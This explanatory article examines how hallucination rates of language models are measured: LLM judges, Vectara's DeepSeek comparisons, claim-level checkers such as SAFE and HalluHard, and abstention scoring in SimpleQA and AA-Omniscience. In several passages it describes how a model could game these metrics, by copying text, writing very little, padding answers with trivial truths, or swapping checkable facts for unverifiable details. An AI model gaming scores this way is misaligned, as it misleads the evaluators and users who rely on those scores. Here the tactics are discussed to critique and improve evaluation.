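A language model used as a judge might score its own writing too highly. To counter this, Google's FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard for answers based on a supplied document, uses judge models from three companies. Tamber and colleagues list them as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. FACTS Grounding also disqualifies answers that ignore the user's request, so a model can't score well with an answer that is faithful to the document but useless to the user.

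Tamber and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having three models judge their own and one another's responses on the 511 tasks. The table shows how many responses each judge labeled as hallucinated.

| Model judged | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini-2.0-Flash | Judge: Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
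| Llama-4-Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The judges show no clear favouritism toward their own responses. o3-mini-high ranked Gemini above itself, Gemini ranked o3-mini-high above itself by two responses, and Llama ranked itself last. The judges differ far more in strictness. For the same o3-mini-high responses, the hallucination rate is 5.7% with Gemini as the judge and 18.4% with Llama. A majority vote of the three judges was more accurate than o3-mini-high alone on RAGTruth's summaries (88.0% balanced accuracy against 84.9%) but less accurate on its questions (83.8% against 85.4%). Tamber and colleagues kept the single judge to save computing costs.

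### Does reasoning make summaries less faithful?

In early 2025 Vectara compared DeepSeek's V3 with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1's hallucination rate on the old leaderboard was almost four times V3's. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o and repeats both comparisons with pairs of judges from FACTS Grounding.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
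|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 had the higher hallucination rate under every judge, but the gap was 10.4 percentage points with HHEM and only 1.1 to 1.4 with language models as judges. Of the OpenAI models, GPT-4o had the lower rate with HHEM, while o1 had the lower rate with the language models. These differences amount to between five and nine summaries in a thousand, too few to show which model hallucinates less.

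Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, reports two more pairs. Measured with HHEM, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had a hallucination rate of 16.1%, against 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 1.8%, against 1.3% for the ordinary version. The reasoning model therefore had the higher rate in all four pairs, but the gap was large in only two.

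Summary length probably doesn't explain the gap between R1 and V3. If every sentence carried the same risk in both models and errors were independent, R1's summaries would have to be nearly four times as long as V3's to raise the rate from V3's 3.9% to R1's 14.3%, which is implausible when both models are instructed to be concise. Under the same assumptions, length could explain the whole gap between o1 and GPT-4o if o1's summaries were about 60% longer.

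A better explanation is that R1 adds background. One source text in the old set reads "Weekly Idol. The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn." R1's summary called it a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the text. R1 also described the 2011 film *Rio* as animated, and it turned the plants in a police report about a "grow house" into cannabis. The cannabis detail is an inference from the text, and the other two come from general knowledge.

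To check how common this was, Vectara randomly picked 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries, and had five people review both summaries.

| Model | Hallucinated | Of these, benign | Of these, not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

If benign additions are excluded, the two models have the same rate. Vectara warns that its way of choosing the articles may have inflated the benign share for R1. The choice still suits this question, because an article on which both summaries got the same verdict doesn't affect the gap between HHEM's two rates. With only 50 articles the result is uncertain, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from true statements that the prompt told R1 to leave out. That would also explain why the gap was smaller when language models judged the summaries. A judge with the FACTS Grounding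 prompt agreed with the human reviewers on only 17% of R1's summaries, mainly because it didn't flag true additions.

Detector error accounts for some of the rest. HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's, and it flagged exactly one summary per article. Given the counts in the table, it must have flagged between 40 and 46 of R1's summaries and between 4 and 10 of V3's, and missed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries that the reviewers considered hallucinated. By missing so many of V3's errors, HHEM exaggerated the gap between the models on these articles. The reviewers found 27 more hallucinated summaries from R1 than from V3, while HHEM flagged between 30 and 42 more.

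Vectara presents the 88% as a reason to prefer HHEM to a language-model judge. This is weak evidence, because a detector that flagged every R1 summary would have agreed with the reviewers 92% of the time.

Vectara's first article suggested that R1 produces many borderline summaries. HHEM's median score was almost the same for both models (0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3), but R1's scores had a standard deviation of 0.23 and V3's only 0.06. A minority of clearly unfaithful summaries would also produce this pattern. The V3 figures also conflict. With a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, fewer than 3% of scores can be below 0.5, yet Vectara gives V3 a hallucination rate of 3.9%. Either the figures come from different sets of summaries or one of them is wrong.

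Vectara also tested whether the reasoning text itself causes hallucinations. It put R1's reasoning about each article into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary from it. V3's rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Adding only the instruction "Let's think step-by-step" lowered it to 1.5%. R1's written reasoning therefore did not make V3 hallucinate more, and V3 may benefit from reasoning of its own.

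The experiment doesn't show whether the training that turned V3 into R1 made the model less likely to keep to a source text. Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara thinks it did. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, he said that developers who train a model to reason have to take care to preserve its other abilities, and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough. His explanation fits the evidence, but nobody outside DeepSeek could test it by comparing versions of R1 trained in different ways.

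The rates above 10% for reasoning models on the new leaderboard again raise the question of whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful, but they don't settle it. Vectara's announcement compares different models, not the same model with and without reasoning, and its prompt forbids inference, so a model that draws sound conclusions from an article can still lose points. In FaithJudge's results, by contrast, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which reasons before it answers, has the lowest rate of the 12 models that Tamber and colleagues list, and o3-mini-high does better than GPT-4o. Reasoning does not in general make summaries less faithful, though some reasoning models add more than the user asked for.

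### How brevity and copying lower the rate

A model can also lower its rate by writing less. Suppose the source text is a 500-word news report about a bridge. One model writes ten short sentences that cover the closure, the cause, the repair costs, the diversion and the reopening date. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing something unsupported and errors are independent, the chance that the summary contains a hallucination is

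1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A second model is just as likely to make an error in each sentence but writes only two sentences, so its rate is about 4%. A third copies one sentence from the report, "The council closed the bridge on Monday." Its rate is zero, although a reader learns almost nothing from the summary.

Vectara's 20% limit on length does not prevent this, because it sets only a maximum. The old leaderboard counted responses of five words or fewer as refusals, so the seven-word copied sentence would have counted as an answer, and the third model would also have had a perfect answer rate. The average length of its summaries would show that it was copying a single short sentence, but average length would not expose a model that copied 100 words from the report.

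Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid hallucinations by their measure if it copies part or all of an article. They still consider the measure useful, because models that write real summaries continue to hallucinate. FaithJudge partly guards against copying by counting responses that fail to summarise the article in any meaningful way as hallucinated. But this makes the rate harder to interpret, since a useless summary may contain nothing false or unsupported. An evaluator could instead list the report's main points and publish, alongside the hallucination rate, the share of them that each summary covers. In the example, the first model would cover all five points and the third only one.

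## Checking the claims in long answers against outside sources

People who ask a chatbot for a biography or an explanation of a treatment usually supply no source text, so the judge has to find evidence elsewhere. Long answers also mix true and false statements, so most evaluators split an answer into atomic claims and check each one.

### Three possible verdicts

Suppose a model writes a short biography of a town's architect. It claims that she designed the library, that the library opened in 1994 and that she learned to sail as a child. The council's website names her as the designer, which supports the first claim, but gives the opening year as 1997, which contradicts the second. Nobody has written about her childhood online, so the judge finds no evidence for or against the third.

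The judge found no support for the date or the sailing, so both are uncorroborated claims, but only the date is known to be wrong. The model may have invented the sailing, or it may have learned of it in training from an interview that has since gone offline. The biography's hallucination rate is one in three if only contradicted claims count, and two in three if all uncorroborated claims count.

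When a search finds no evidence for a claim, the claim may be false, or true but unpublished. The evidence may also be in a file the judge can't open, or the judge may have searched for the wrong words. Many checkers have only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", so they give a wrong date the same verdict as an unconfirmed hobby.

### The standard procedure

Most current checkers are based on two tools. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. It splits a model's biography of a notable person into atomic claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search, so it can check subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. They released it with LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers about people, places and broader concepts.

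*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. A language model extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query and receives snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each result. It reads them before writing the next query, and after five rounds it decides whether the results support the claim. Because SAFE relies on snippets, it can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out. It can also accept a false claim when the snippet is ambiguous.

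OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the full instructions for a similar checker, which OpenAI used on questions from LongFact and FActScore. The reasoning model o3 performs every step, starting with listing the factual claims in an answer. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama yields six claims: he is an American politician, is an attorney, was the 44th president, served from 2009 to 2017, is a Democrat, and was the first African American president.

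The instructions exclude from the list anything imaginative (such as the events of a short story), claims unrelated to the question, and repeats of claims already listed. The remaining claims go in batches of ten to other instances of o3, which may run up to three web searches per claim. They mark each claim true, false or unsure and cite the pages they relied on.

The last step is to calculate an average error rate, either by pooling the claims from all answers or by averaging each answer's error rate. Suppose one answer has 5 claims and another has 45, and each contains one false claim. Pooling gives 2 errors in 50, or 4%, while averaging the two rates (20% and 2.2%) gives 11%. Pooling gives more weight to long answers, so readers need to know which method the evaluator used.

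### Errors from splitting

The number of claims in an answer depends on the splitter. If the Obama answer gave the wrong year for the end of his presidency, one of its six claims would be false, a rate of 17%. A splitter that listed the start and end of his term separately would produce seven claims and a rate of 14%. A splitter that kept the two sentences whole would produce a rate of 50%. Two hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims.

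Splitting an answer can also make a correct statement look false by removing its context. Fan and colleagues found this problem in computer code. An answer may define a function in one line and use it in another, and a web search for the function alone finds nothing. So they have the judge read each programming answer as a whole.

A related problem can arise when a model without web access writes that it can't find reliable information on a topic. The splitter might turn this remark about the model's own knowledge into a claim about the topic, so OpenAI tells the checker to watch for this mistake. OpenAI also gives the checker the original question and answer, and the checker may count a claim as an error only if the evidence contradicts both the claim and the original answer.

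This safeguard works in only one direction, since it doesn't catch claims that the splitter leaves out. Suppose an answer states that a mayor resigned because of an audit, when he actually resigned because he was ill. A splitter might list "the mayor resigned" and "there was an audit", both of which are true. The list omits the false claim that the audit caused the resignation, so the checker never examines it.

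### Trivial claims and F1@K

A model can lower its claim-level rate by adding unnecessary true statements. An answer with two false claims out of ten has a rate of 20%. Adding ten obvious true claims lowers the rate to 10%, but the two errors remain. OpenAI's rule against irrelevant claims removes digressions, but it keeps statements that are relevant and obvious, such as "Barack Obama is an American politician".

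The opposite strategy is to write very little. Wei and colleagues designed a score called F1@K to discourage it. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of supported claims a reader would want. Then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

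An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Precision is the share of claims that pass, so 1 minus precision is the answer's hallucination rate. Recall measures how much of the desired amount the answer delivers. F1 averages precision and recall in a way that keeps the score low if either one is low. With *K* set to 20, three answers to the same question might score as follows.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
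|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Long | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long, with ten obvious truths added | 26 | 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The long answer scores twice as high as the short one despite its four unsupported claims, but this result depends on *K*. If a reader wants only five facts, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.89. F1@K also doesn't prevent padding, since obvious truths count towards *K* like any others. It is a reasonable measure of how informative an answer is. However, a patient reading about drug doses may care much more about the four unsupported claims than about the extra detail, so evaluators should publish precision separately.

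### HALoGEN and HalluHard

HALoGEN, which Ravichander and colleagues published in 2025, has 10,923 prompts in nine domains. Because no single encyclopedia or search engine suits every subject, it checks small units of each answer against a source chosen for the domain. The researchers ran it on 14 models. According to Fan and colleagues, larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones on prompts that called for an answer, but not necessarily on prompts where the model should have refused.

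Questions about well-documented subjects have become easy for language models. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, even without web access. Their own benchmark, HalluHard, asks about less familiar material. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research-paper questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

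Each conversation has three turns. The model being tested answers an opening question, then two follow-up questions from another language model playing the user. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. In every domain except programming, the researchers used 100 opening questions and checked five randomly chosen claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and domain.

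The judge, a version of GPT-5-mini, looks for the source that the model cited. It runs up to five rounds of searches, stopping when it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it opens full web pages and PDFs and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text from them. It then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source backs the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated. If the judge can't decide, the claim goes to a model that runs its own web searches.

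The table shows some of the results as percentages. The first three rate columns count claims, and the programming column counts answers with at least one invented package, import or function call. The published average combines all four. The last column, computed from the published rates, averages only the first three.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Published average | Claims only |
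|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
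| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 77.5 |

Mixing the two units narrows the gap between the best systems. With web search, Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2-thinking by 8 percentage points in the published average and by 15 when only claims are counted. All of these models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

The judge checks whether the cited source supports each claim, so a correct survival rate attributed to the wrong guideline would fail. A rate of 30% therefore means that the judge found 30% of the cited claims unsupported by their sources, though some of those claims may be true. The test resembles the closed-domain tests of summaries, except that the model chooses its own source. Uncited claims can't fail, because the judge extracts only claims that come with a reference.

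For research questions, Fan and colleagues measure faulty references separately from content that the source does not support. Without web search, 38.6% of the claims by Opus 4.5 had a faulty reference, and 83.9% had unsupported content. With web search, the figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search helps a model find a real paper more than it helps the model report the paper correctly, partly because many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

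Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. In the domains that require citations, the hallucination rate rises in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappear later. In programming, the hallucination rate falls in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions are about smaller problems.

More reasoning does not always reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 28.8% with a little, but it rose to 33.5% at the medium setting before falling to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.

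To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched. The automatic judges' verdicts are compared with the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does it back the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
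| SAFE and the students | 94.0 | 81.8 |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0 | 87.9 |

Reading full texts seems to help, but the test has so few claims that the 6-point advantage over SAFE amounts to about seven verdicts. The test also covers only research questions, so it gives little information about the judge's accuracy on law or medicine.

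Checking a fixed number of claims per answer gives every answer about the same weight, but it does not reward an answer for including more facts. A model that gives five safe facts still gets a lower error rate than one that gives thirty useful facts and gets three of them wrong. Fan and colleagues are therefore only partly right that this method prevents models from gaining by writing less.

### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

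OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models on public benchmark questions and on prompts like those in real ChatGPT conversations. On the LongFact and FActScore benchmarks, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, with or without web access. On the ChatGPT-like prompts, where a model with web access graded the answers, it made about 2.8 times fewer. The two tests use different grading procedures, but the gap suggests that progress on benchmark questions about notable people and well-documented topics overstates progress in ordinary use. In the benchmark test, o3 was a grader as well as one of the models tested, but bias towards its own answers can't explain the result because it rated them much worse than GPT-5's.

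OpenAI checked its grader for the production-like test by having people assess the same claims, and their assessments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, and concluded that the grader was good enough.

These figures are hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims were incorrect. If the claims in the human check were typical, the grader marked at most about 13% of them as incorrect. Because people disagreed with the grader on 25% of the claims, they must have rejected at least 12% that the grader accepted, and would therefore have reported about as many errors as the grader, or more. The sample may instead have contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged, but then the 75% agreement rate does not describe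 the grader's accuracy on ordinary claims.

Rates from different OpenAI system cards are also not comparable. The original GPT-5 card, from 2025, reported that GPT-5 Thinking made incorrect claims in 4.5% of cases and had a major error in 4.8% of its responses. According to the website Aigazine, the later GPT-5.2 card gave rates of about 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. One rate fell and the other rose, so something in the test or the model must have changed. Readers can compare the later card's rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% and 5.8%, with its rates for GPT-5 Thinking, but not with those in the original card.

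OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors, with identifying details removed. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially likely to elicit hallucinations, so the error rates should be much higher than in normal use. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings with very little reasoning.

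The test may favour the newer model because OpenAI chose conversations that users had flagged for an earlier model's mistakes. If GPT-5.6 Sol made some of those mistakes, those conversations were selected for its failures, and a different model of equal quality would look better on them. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few inventions that sound plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject.

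### Claims without evidence either way

Figures in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) show how much the missing-evidence verdict matters. In the study, groups of six model instances answered 1,317 questions and read one another's answers over several rounds. The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. A checker sorted the resulting 85,022 claims into supported, hallucinated and unverifiable.

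| Questions | Claims | Hallucinated | Unverifiable | Rate without unverifiable claims | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 51,242 | 3,146 | 1,115 | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| TriviaQA | 33,780 | 2,394 | 1,074 | 7.1% | 10.3% |
| Both | 85,022 | 5,540 | 2,189 | 6.5% | 9.1% |

Counting unverifiable claims as hallucinations raises the overall rate from 6.5% to 9.1%. Excluding them from both the hallucination count and the total number of claims gives 6.7%. Jamshidi writes that TruthfulQA produced the larger share of unsupported claims, but his counts show the opposite.

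The example shows how the arithmetic works, but it isn't a useful estimate of how often models hallucinate. The answers were short, averaging fewer than three claims, and in some runs Jamshidi deliberately planted false claims or corrupted the checker. Two people reviewed 1,000 of the claims, and the checker's verdicts matched theirs on 92.7%, which leaves a mismatch of about 7%, slightly larger than the hallucination rate. The mismatches mainly involved ambiguous claims, incomplete evidence and statements that combined several facts.

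One good reason to count unverifiable claims is that a reader can't safely rely on a statement they can't confirm, even if it is true. Another is that leaving these claims out creates a bad incentive. A model trained to reduce its rate of contradicted claims can improve its score by replacing checkable facts with details nobody can verify. For example, the architect's biography would score better if the model replaced the library's opening date with a second story about her childhood.

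The main objection is that the rate then measures the search tool as well as the model. A judge that reads PDFs finds support for claims that a judge limited to snippets marks unsupported, so a better search tool lowers the rate even though the answers stay the same. Counting missing evidence as error also penalises true answers about people, places and languages with little coverage online. Developers could respond by training models to avoid these subjects, even when the model has correct information about them.

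Finding nothing in a search is stronger evidence against a claim if a true claim would have left a record. Other pages repeat the titles of published papers, and registries list installable software packages. If a thorough search finds no record of a paper or package, the model most likely invented it, so Fan and colleagues treat a citation they can't locate as a hallucination. A person's childhood hobby leaves no such record, so finding no mention of it proves very little.

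Evaluators should therefore publish the three verdicts separately. In Jamshidi's data, 6.5% of claims were contradicted, and adding the unverifiable ones brings the rate to 9.1%. If the other verdicts are correct, the true share of false claims lies between those two rates. The gap between them matters more as models improve. If contradicted claims fell to 1% and unverifiable ones stayed at 2.6%, the rate would be 1% or 3.6%, depending on whether unverifiable claims counted as false. OpenAI lets its checker answer "unsure", but neither its account of the test nor the published instructions explain how that verdict affects the rate.

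### A judge who knows the answers

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, avoided the search problem by asking models about himself. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked every false statement from his own knowledge. He is not widely known and has no known namesakes, so a wrong statement can't be about someone else.

His results list 33 models, which he queried between April 2025 and February 2026. He found no false facts in 13 of the biographies, including those by GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1's biography had two false facts, Gemini 3 Pro's had four and Grok 4's had nine. The biography by the open model gpt-oss-20b had at least ten.

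Monperrus did not count the true claims, so these are counts of errors, not rates. The longest biography, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was eight times the length of the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano and had none. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true but points out that it gave him no biography. The test used one prompt about one person, so small differences between models mean little.

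A checker with few public sources could miss some of these errors. Monperrus received his doctorate in 2008, but several models gave the year as 2007 or 2009. A university record could settle the date. Grok 4 listed photography among his interests, and Monperrus writes that it is not one of them. A web search would probably find nothing about this, so a judge that labels claims supported, contradicted or unverifiable would mark it unverifiable. A rate based only on contradicted claims would then leave it out.

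A search might also lead a checker to accept something false. DeepSeek V3.1 credited Monperrus with a program called RepairThemAll, which his former students wrote without him. A checker could easily mistake pages that mention both the program and Monperrus for support, especially if it reads only search snippets. Monperrus did not run a web-based checker on the same biographies, so his study doesn't show how often either mistake would happen.

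Models also have trouble with thinly documented subjects, for which a checker is least likely to find evidence. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about ones they had made up. The models declined to answer more often about the made-up items than about the real ones, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about the real ones for them to attempt a guess.

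Even a judge with complete knowledge has to decide what counts as one error. Monperrus reports eight incorrect facts for GPT-4 in his text but seven in his table. His method also takes time, so he tested whether language models could do the marking, given a list of all the false statements he had found. Gemini 3 Pro caught 87.5% of the listed errors, and 98.7% of the passages it flagged matched an error on the list. GPT-4o mini caught 34%, and only a quarter of its flags were correct.

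Checking a text for known errors is much easier than finding new ones. But a judge working from a list of known errors will pass any false statement that isn't on it, as Monperrus acknowledges. OpenAI's measure of whether Astra repeats a user-flagged error has the same limit. A model can avoid the flagged error but make a different one, which only the broader count of errors would catch.

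## Short factual questions, wrong answers and abstention

Anyone checking a long answer has to find evidence for every claim in it. Tests made of short factual questions avoid that search because they come with an answer key, and a grader only has to compare each response with the key. The test makers still have to decide how to score an abstention, such as "I don't know". The same set of responses from one OpenAI model gives a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on how the evaluator treats abstentions.

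### Tests with an answer key

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. People wrote its 4,326 questions so that each has one short answer that doesn't change over time, and they kept only questions that GPT models of the time had got wrong at least once. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers at Google later published SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 of the questions that leaves out duplicates and questions with wrong reference answers. Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and the test will count the remaining 3% of its answers as hallucinations.

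OpenAI writes that some models now get close to 100% on simple tests like SimpleQA. The two models in its comparison answer fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, so the near-perfect scores probably come from systems that can search the web.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, built a harder test called AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. A program built on GPT-5 drafts questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards any that are ambiguous or depend on one particular text, such as a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. The company also tries the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set is difficult. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favour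 OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote it.

The tested model has no documents or tools. It is instructed to give only the answer, and to say clearly if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original study, then assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the answer key is 24.8. The response "25" is graded partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response saying the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

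Hedged responses also count as not attempted. In one of the grader's examples, a model writes that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the model gets no credit for naming him and no penalty for naming Goldman.

Some of the grader's instructions conflict. The grader should accept "100.2 million" when the key is "100 million", but mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key is 28. It should also accept 1.75 metres for a man's height when the key is 1.73, although another instruction requires numbers to match to the last significant figure. These conflicts probably affect few questions, but grading does affect the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, it reported slightly higher scores and attributed them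 to more robust grading.

### Three denominators

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Three different rates use the same count of wrong answers:

wrong answers per question = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

wrong answers per attempt = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*)

wrong answers per question not answered correctly = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

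Artificial Analysis uses the last formula for its "hallucination rate". Jackson and colleagues describe this rate as how often a model attempts a question it can't get right. The formula is slightly more lenient than that description, because a partially correct answer is an attempt but doesn't count as a hallucination.

OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models, with no separate grade for partial answers. The last three columns show the results of applying the formulas to OpenAI's figures.

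| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |

For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the rate per attempt is 26 / (22 + 26), or 54%, and the rate per question not answered correctly is 26 / (26 + 52), or 33%.

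The rate per question shows how often the model will give a wrong answer to questions like these. Someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it needs the rate per attempt. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gives are wrong, so it is still a poor source by that measure. Artificial Analysis's rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. On those, o4-mini nearly always gives a wrong answer, while gpt-5-thinking-mini usually abstains.

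Artificial Analysis's rate can get worse when a model learns more, because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20 / 60, or 33%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on. It now has 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions, so its rate rises to 20 / 40, or 50%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before and is more useful.

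### Results on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis ranks models by a score that it originally called the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstentions and partial answers earn nothing. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. The table covers four of the models in Jackson and colleagues, who report accuracy for all four, the index for Claude 4.1 Opus and the hallucination rate for the other three. The remaining figures are calculated from these. The middle column leaves out partial answers.

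| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of answers fully right or wrong | Artificial Analysis's rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four on Artificial Analysis's definition, but also the highest share of wrong answers among the answers it gives. Jackson and colleagues call it more reliable than other models of similar accuracy. They sensibly suggest using such models with search tools, because a model that recognises what it doesn't know can look it up. Without a search tool, Haiku would give more wrong answers than right ones to these questions.

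Among models whose size is public, larger ones generally answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led on accuracy because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters.

Accuracy has risen a great deal since then. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the leaderboard for the 6,000-question version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with an index of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43.

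In October 2026 the company moved to a new version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It removed saturated questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and renamed the index the "net score". Most models score lower on the new version, and the company cautions that this reflects the change in questions, not a decline in the models. Fable 5.1 instead rose slightly, to 68% accuracy and a net score of 46. Removing easy questions should lower a model's accuracy, so the gain probably has another cause, such as a change in grading or in how the company ran the model.

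Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which imply that it answers 22% of all questions incorrectly.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Artificial Analysis's rate |
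|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

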